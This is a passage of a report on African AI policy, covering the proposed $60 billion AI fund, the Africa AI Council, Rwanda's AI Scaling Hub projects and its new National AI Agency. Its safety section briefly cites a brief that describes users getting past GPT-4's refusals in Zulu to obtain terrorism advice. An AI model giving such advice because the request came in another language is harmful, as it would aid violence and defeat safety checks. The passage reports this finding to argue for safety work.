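The $60 billion is a proposal. No government, development bank or donor appears to have paid into the fund or publicly pledged a share.

Some early reports made the fund sound more definite than the Declaration does. African Business wrote of a resolution "establishing" the fund, and Owili wrote of a deal to raise at least $60 billion. The Declaration says that the fund "will be established", but not who will establish it or pay for it. The best description comes from Rugege. At the unveiling, according to The New Times, Rugege spoke of "ambitions to raise" the money.

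Nine months later the fund was "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no public timetable and no formula for dividing contributions between governments, development banks and private investors. A Senegalese official had warned in May 2025 that nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit, because it was unclear how the fund would be governed. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful and saw the fund's costing as evidence of serious intent, but the Declaration does not break down the $60 billion.

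The News Ghana article wrongly counts Congo among the signatories, and it calls the Council's structure unclear even though Smart Africa had announced the members two months earlier. Its main point about the fund is sound, because the Declaration contains no funding formula.

Governments would struggle to provide much of the money. Average public debt was 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to African Development Bank figures cited by News Ghana. Private investors have so far provided much less than the proposed fund, which is almost 300 times as large as the total African start-ups raised for AI in two years, a little over $200 million. Akogo told African Business that venture capitalists at the summit were looking for deals, but that the high cost of running AI projects in Africa sometimes put them off.

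Two other sums are easy to confuse with the fund. The Gates Foundation's money for the AI Scaling Hub goes to a single programme in Rwanda. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP launched a separate scheme in Nairobi. eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) says the scheme aims to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035, which, like the fund's figure, is a target. The bank was an obvious backer for the Kigali fund, and the launch suggests that it preferred to start its own scheme.

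### The Africa AI Council

The Council has made more progress than the fund, though later than planned. In February 2025, TechAfrica News (2025) reported that Smart Africa would present the Council's 15 members at the Kigali summit. The summit's Declaration only endorsed the idea of a council, although ENA reported that the summit had "launched" it. Nominations stayed open until 12 September, according to iAfrica, and Smart Africa announced the members in November at its Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea.

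More than 400 people from 57 nationalities had applied, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a Smart Africa press release. Seven members are the ICT ministers of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight, whom Smart Africa calls independent, come from the following organisations:

| Kind of organisation | Independent members' affiliations |
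|---|---|
| Technology and telecoms companies | Google, Microsoft, Orange, InstaDeep |
| Research and African-language AI | University of Pretoria, Masakhane African Languages Hub |
| Philanthropy | Gates Foundation |
| Media | Tunisie Haut Débit |

These members are independent of governments, but some have a commercial interest in the Council's advice. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and AI services to African governments, and the Declaration commits those governments to an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. The members' knowledge of the industry may be useful, but the Council would need rules on conflicts of interest when advising on procurement or computing.

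The centre has no seat on the Council, though its host minister, Paula Ingabire, has one. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) report in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a Brookings Institution brief, that the centre, Qhala and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had joined Smart Africa to develop the Council's strategy and provide its secretariat.

The Council first met in person in Barcelona in early March 2026, alongside the mobile industry's annual trade fair. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reports that Smart Africa's AI director spoke of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but names no decision or document. The Council is supposed to give "strategic, actionable recommendations", but it does not seem to have published any by early December 2026,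 and there is no report of another in-person meeting.

On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to turn the continent's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The Collective could help carry out the Council's advice once the Council issues any, but it also adds another body when the Council has yet to show much work.

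### A safety agenda for the Council

Wiaterek and colleagues wanted the Council to take up AI safety from the start. They expected it to concentrate on innovation and avoid calling for heavy regulation, and they thought African governments were paying too little attention to severe risks. One reason they gave was that safeguards work less well in African languages, in which language models produce more false claims and users can get around refusals more easily. The brief cites GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which gave advice on committing terrorism when testers asked in Zulu.

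Wiaterek and colleagues proposed two steps. The Council would first convene a working group of existing African safety experts, who could start at once on writing a common African position on AI risks and representing the Council in international talks. A permanent regional task force would then replace the group or work beside it. Its staff would check whether AI models used on the continent met safety standards, and study how the risks differed there. Wiaterek and colleagues favoured a regional body because many countries would need one or two years, or longer, to build national institutions. As those institutions matured, the task force would become a forum for them to compare methods.

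This would be a sensible use of scarce specialists, but the Council does not appear to have adopted it. Smart Africa chose the members to cover six themes (infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance), and none of the 15 comes from an organisation devoted to AI safety. Safety could fit under governance, which includes regulation, standards and ethics. The centre is well placed to raise the subject because Rugege reviews the international safety report and the centre helps to run the Council's secretariat. There is no public evidence that it has used this connection.

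### Kigali as a voice for African states

At the close of the 2025 summit, Rugege asked delegates to report on progress "next time we meet". The organisers do not seem to have held or scheduled a second summit. Other cities have hosted similar meetings. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that AI was a leading subject at the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026. Smart Africa's director general, Lacina Koné, was due to speak at a Pan African AI Summit in Accra that September (allAfrica, 2026, *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit*).

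Supporters of the Kigali summit value it partly as a symbol. Bilal Mateen of the health organisation PATH, who moderated one of the sessions, told African Business that no single event would solve every problem, but that such meetings kept up momentum and moved the conversation beyond the G7. Koné made a more practical case at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, in a session recorded in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). Koné argued that if outsiders train AI systems on Africa's more than 2,000 languages, Africans will have to live with the resulting cultural biases. Few African countries are large enough to change how a foreign company trains its models, so acting together would help.

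An earlier Kigali summit also produced a lasting institution. Seven countries adopted Smart Africa's founding manifesto there in 2013, and by November 2025 its board included 42 heads of state. Rwanda's standing has continued to rise. In July 2026, President Kagame became co-chair of the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, according to allAfrica's *Kagame Named Co-Chair of New Global Commission On Ai* (2026). Kagame already chaired Smart Africa's board, and his appointment is not evidence of the centre's influence.

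The Declaration's lack of money is a more serious problem than its lack of enforcement. The signatories promised a specific sum, $60 billion, with no named contributors, and most of their plans for computing depend on it. A smaller fund with named contributors would have been more useful. Enforcement matters less because a binding text would probably have attracted far fewer than 52 countries, and a voluntary one can still help officials agree on data standards or copy each other's policies.

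African countries also need someone to speak for them as a group if they are to have a common voice. The Council could do this, since the African Union and 52 governments endorsed it, but it would first have to publish a position. Until then, African countries will mostly speak for themselves, as Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria do through their separate nominees to the safety report's panel.

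## From policy to deployment: the AI Scaling Hub and the National AI Agency, 2025 to 2026

The centre's largest known programme is the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which is meant to bring tested AI tools into wide use in health, farming and schools. The Gates Foundation agreed to fund it in April 2025. The government announced five projects and expected the first tools to be working in 2026, but by early December there was no public record that any had launched. In June 2026 the Cabinet approved a National AI Agency with a similar purpose and a wider mandate. President Paul Kagame appointed the Hub's director to a senior post at the agency in October.

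### Funding the Hub

ICT minister Paula Ingabire and Trevor Mundel, the Gates Foundation's president of global health, signed the AI Scaling Hub agreement on 3 April 2025, during the Kigali summit. Langat (2025), in *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa*, reported that it was worth $7.5 million over three years. The centre would host the Hub, and other countries in the region could take part. Rwanda's hub was the first of four that the foundation planned in Africa.

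Neither side seems to have explained why the centre was chosen as host, but it had some obvious advantages. It belonged to the ministry that signed the agreement, and it had already worked with health start-ups and on the Babylon triage pilot.

In October 2025 Yves Iradukunda, minister of state at MINICT, told senators that the funding had risen to $17.5 million, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), lists only $7,374,838 for the centre, committed in November 2025 for 34 months, to about September 2028. That is close to the original promise but about $10 million less than Iradukunda's total. The rest may go to other organisations or arrive in later grants.

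The Hub was still hiring at that point. C4IR Rwanda advertised for someone to run the health projects (*Project Manager -Health*, 2025), with applications due at the end of October. It also advertised for the Hub's technical lead (*Head, Artificial Intelligence*), with a deadline of 24 November. The government had therefore chosen its flagship projects before the Hub had the specialists to manage them.

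The Hub offers projects money, computing power, mentoring and advice on regulation so they can move from prototype to wide use. Part of the budget is for local start-ups. The health manager keeps each medical project in line with national digital health policy, and the head of AI sets the technical direction. The most important part of the process is how much evidence a tool needs before it can move from a trial to clinics or schools across the country, and the centre does not appear to have published this.

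### The five projects

Iradukunda's briefing in October 2025 is still the latest detailed public account of the projects.

| Project | Intended users | What the tool would provide | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine | Rural and low-income patients, community health workers | Symptom checks, advice in Kinyarwanda, remote consultations and prescriptions | In development by Irembo, October 2025 |
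| Medicine supply | Rwanda Medical Supply, the state distributor | Forecasts of demand, price comparisons and assessments of suppliers | Planned, October 2025 |
| Ultrasound | Nurses and midwives in primary care | An estimate of gestational age and a warning of high-risk pregnancy | Planned, October 2025 |
| Farm advice | Smallholders, particularly women and young people | Local advice on crops, pests, soil and markets | Planned, October 2025 |
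| School assessment | Teachers of grades 1 to 5 | Marks in English and mathematics, learning gaps and report cards | Planned, October 2025 |

Iradukunda expected the first set of applications to be operational in 2026. Some may be running in a few places without an announcement, but there are no published launch dates, user numbers or evaluations for any of them.

The telemedicine project is the closest to the centre's earlier work. Irembo, the company behind Rwanda's online government services, plans to let patients use it by voice, text message, web or the short-code menus that work on basic phones. The software would apparently advise patients directly, rather than advising a nurse as Babylon's tool did, so there might be no one to catch a mistake before the patient acted on it.

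In the school project, teachers would photograph pupils' answer sheets and software would mark them. The government cites similar systems in India, which completed 6.23 million assessments in one year. That is good evidence that the method can handle large numbers of pupils, but it doesn't show that the pupils learned more.

### How the ultrasound tool would work

A pregnancy scan normally requires a trained sonographer to find particular views of the fetus, measure them and interpret the results. The Hub's project would let a nurse or midwife with minimal training do the scan in a local clinic. The operator moves a portable probe across the woman's abdomen in simple sweeps, and the software analyses the images to estimate the size of the fetus and take other measurements. In under ten minutes, it returns a result that includes the gestational age (how far along the pregnancy is) and whether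 the pregnancy appears to be high-risk. The nurse or midwife would then decide whether to refer the woman to a hospital.

Software that estimates a fetus's age from its size can mistake an older fetus that is growing poorly for a younger, healthy one. It then reports a normal early pregnancy, and the nurse has no reason to refer the woman. The software can also make the opposite error and judge a healthy fetus too small for its age, which sends the woman on a costly, unnecessary journey.

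Mistakes are more likely if the operator sweeps the probe badly, or if the developers trained the software on images from other machines and populations. Even a correct warning helps little if the woman cannot reach a hospital that has the staff to treat her.

### Safeguards on paper

The fullest public description of the Hub's safeguards is a job advert, C4IR Rwanda's *Lead, Data Governance & AI Safety*. The post is full-time, on a three-year contract. Four of its duties bear directly on a tool like the ultrasound reader:

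- Risk assessment: the lead must assess the risks of every AI system throughout its life. For ultrasound, these would include missing a fetus that is growing poorly.
- Audits: the lead must set up regular checks on each system. An auditor could compare the software's readings with a sonographer's on the same women.
- Model documentation: the lead must set standards for recording and explaining how a model works. A useful record would state the stages of pregnancy at which the developers tested it.
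- Dataset checks: the lead must make sure that data is unbiased, representative and of high quality. Here that would mean finding out whether the training images resembled scans from Rwandan clinics.

The lead also trains staff and partners, secures access to data and enforces compliance with the 2021 data protection law. No results of this work are public, and the centre does not appear to have released a risk assessment, an audit or model documentation for any of the five projects.

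The lead's independence is also doubtful. The lead reports to the Hub's director, whose job is to get tools into wide use, and the job advert lists no power to stop a launch. A reviewer outside the Hub could more easily recommend a delay. Rwanda has no AI law that requires such a review, so for now the Hub would have to arrange one voluntarily.

### Testing AI advice with community health workers

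Separately from the Hub, the centre has been a partner in a study of medical AI for community health workers, who provide basic care in their own areas, often without formal clinical training. According to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, the worker's phone records a consultation and software transcribes it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the transcript and suggests whether to refer the patient, what the illness might be and how to manage it. A panel of experts then evaluates the advice.

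Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) published the protocol as *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*. They planned to record 800 consultations, 400 in each of two districts, and mainly to measure whether referral decisions were appropriate. The sample was large enough to detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points, so the study could miss a smaller benefit that would still matter to patients. It was also observational, so it could compare the quality of decisions but not show whether patients recovered better with AI advice. Recruitment began in July 2025, and the researchers expected results late that year. A year later, they do not appear to be public.

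An overlapping group of researchers tested models on written questions instead. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, used 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. It compared answers from five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with answers from local clinicians. Real questions from Rwandan health workers make a better test than foreign medical exams, but a written question already contains the facts the health worker thought important. In a consultation, the worker still has to find them. The models are also several generations old as of late 2026. It is unclear whether the centre had any part in this study.

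### Horizon1000 and the centre

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a larger health programme. They committed $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). The tools are meant to support health workers and take over some of their paperwork. Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four. Bill Gates said the programme would later expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria (Health Policy Watch, *Gates and OpenAI team up to pilot AI solutions to African healthcare*).

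The centre has no announced role in Horizon1000. It shares a funder with the programme, and its host minister, Ingabire, spoke about AI in Rwandan healthcare around the launch. These connections make some contact likely but are not evidence that the centre manages or receives any of the $50 million. Horizon1000 should therefore not count towards the Hub's budget or results.

The two programmes face some of the same problems. Adegoke points to unreliable electricity and internet connections, and to maintenance costs that health systems may struggle to meet when donors leave. Language is also a problem for both, and Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI and open data company Digital Umuganda, warned that tools that did not work in Kinyarwanda would hinder care, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). Irembo plans to give advice in Kinyarwanda,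 which would address this if the software understands patients well enough to judge their symptoms.

### Why the government wanted an agency

By early 2026 Rwanda had several separate AI programmes in health alone. Besides the Hub and Horizon1000, the health ministry had opened a Health Intelligence Center to analyse medical data in real time. The government had also signed a three-year agreement with the AI company Anthropic covering health, education and public administration, as noted in GovInsider's *Africa's biggest AI risk isn't being left behind. It's being misread*, which Rwanda's envoy to Singapore, Innocent Bagamba Muhizi, co-wrote.

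Ingabire gave this fragmentation as the reason for a new body, telling The New Times that AI work was spread across several institutions and that none had "a single mandate" to lead it nationally. Coordination had been one of the tasks of MINICT's Responsible AI Office since the 2023 policy, so her explanation implies that an office inside one ministry was not enough.

The Cabinet approved the National AI Agency on 8 June 2026. Its task is to speed up AI development, adoption, governance and investment, according to allAfrica's *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). Ingabire listed five problems for it to solve: slow implementation, too little AI-ready data and computing power, a shortage of talent and a lack of investment. The agency is to help ministries choose uses for AI and take them beyond experiments. It may also provide shared infrastructure for companies.

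The National AI Agency's regulatory role is less clear. KT Press' *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026) reported that the agency would coordinate regulation, while Ingabire spoke more loosely of ethics, safety and support for governance. An agency can coordinate other regulators without having the power to inspect or fine companies. If it got those powers, it would have to police the same companies it was trying to attract.

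Details of the agency have come out slowly. Nkurunziza (2026), in *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*, noted in June that the government had not published its structure or timetable. Kagame appointed three senior officials on 27 October, according to allAfrica's *National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026):

- Olivier Twagirayezu, director of the Hub since 2025 and a former manager at Smart Africa, became chief operations officer.
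- Jessica Ingabire, who had studied technology policy at MIT and worked as an analyst in the president's office, became chief delivery officer.
- Robert Kayinamura became chief strategy and partnerships officer.

None of the three is the chief executive, and the government does not appear to have named one. It has also not published a budget for the agency, or a law or order that sets out its powers. Cabinet approved creating the agency, but that approval does not define what the agency can require of companies or other ministries.

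### Does the agency replace the centre?

Ingabire told The New Times that the agency was "not replacing" the centre but building on its foundation. She said the centre develops policy, brings interested groups together and experiments with regulation, while the agency puts AI into use.

| Function | The centre | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and regulation | Drafts policy and tests rules | Supports AI governance, ethics and safety |
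| Bringing AI into wide use | Hosts the Hub | Main task, for the whole country |
| Computing and investment | Offers computing and funding to Hub projects | Expands national computing and attracts investment |
| Talent | Trains people involved in Hub projects | Develops and attracts AI specialists |
| International work | Belongs to the C4IR network and helps run the Africa AI Council's secretariat | Forms international partnerships |
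| Technologies other than AI | Included | Not included |

The Hub belongs to the centre, but its job is to move AI tools from pilots to wide use, which Ingabire assigned to the agency. If the government applied her division of work strictly, the Hub would move to the agency, and the centre would lose its largest known source of funding.

There is no sign yet of a formal transfer. The Gates grant lists the centre as recipient and runs until 2028, so moving the Hub would probably require the foundation's agreement. The centre also remains part of the Forum's network, and neither the government nor the Forum has announced its closure. Ingabire's statement is therefore correct as far as the public record shows.

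The change in personnel, however, suggests that the agency may be absorbing the Hub. Twagirayezu, the Hub's most experienced senior official, moved to the agency, and the centre does not appear to have announced a successor. allAfrica's report on the appointments describes the Hub as an existing programme under MINICT that the agency builds on, and does not mention the centre. One move does not prove absorption, and it may help the two cooperate. But the agency now has the official who knows the five projects best and the mandate to expand them.

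A written agreement could settle the matter. The centre could keep the early trials and the tests of safety rules, and hand a tool to the agency once the tool met a published standard of evidence. This would also separate the people who judge whether a tool is ready from those under pressure to expand its use. The government has not announced such an agreement.

### Delivery and scarce specialists

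The New Times welcomed the agency in its editorial *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (allAfrica, 2026), but warned against a bureaucracy that duplicated existing work. The paper called for measurable goals and adequate funding, and wanted to judge the agency by its benefits to farmers, patients, businesses and young workers rather than by policies and conferences. Ingabire says the agency will avoid duplication by using the partnerships and projects that the centre and other institutions already have. She has also said that "readiness is not the same as delivery", so the government and its critics agree on the aim. The government has not yet published targets for measuring its progress.

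allAfrica's *Early-Stage Startups Highlight Gaps New Ai Agency Could Solve* (2026) reported that young companies were calling for better infrastructure and more opportunities in the private sector. Samuel Mizero, whose start-up UMVA AI gives young programmers access to AI coding tools, called the agency timely. Ingabire has offered start-ups expertise and partnerships, but has described shared infrastructure only as a possibility.

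The shortage of specialists will be harder to fix. Carl Mabuka, the software manager who had struggled to find a Kinyarwanda language-model specialist, asked in allAfrica whether the agency would "fix a talent shortage" or "supervise one". He wrote that a good Rwandan engineer could work remotely for a Berlin company and earn in a month what a local contract paid in a quarter. Training more engineers would therefore not be enough if they worked for foreign employers. Mabuka acknowledged that a larger pool of engineers would help his own company.

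The government has responded mainly by expanding education. At the launch of the 2023 policy, Ingabire said that 70 per cent of it concerned skills, according to Nkurunziza. Moses Mugisha's later, inflated figure probably came from this remark. In July 2026 the Cabinet approved a Rwanda Institute of Computing, part of the University of Rwanda, to offer advanced degrees in AI and cybersecurity. KT Press reported that the institute would open that September and admit students from the Rwanda Coding Academy, an existing school for young programmers.

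The institute could increase the number of specialists, but it does not address the pay gap that draws them to foreign employers. Its graduates will also come too late for the Hub's current projects, most of which should be finished or in wide use before the Gates grant ends in 2028. Until then, the agency, the Hub and private companies will compete for the same few people, as Twagirayezu's move has shown.
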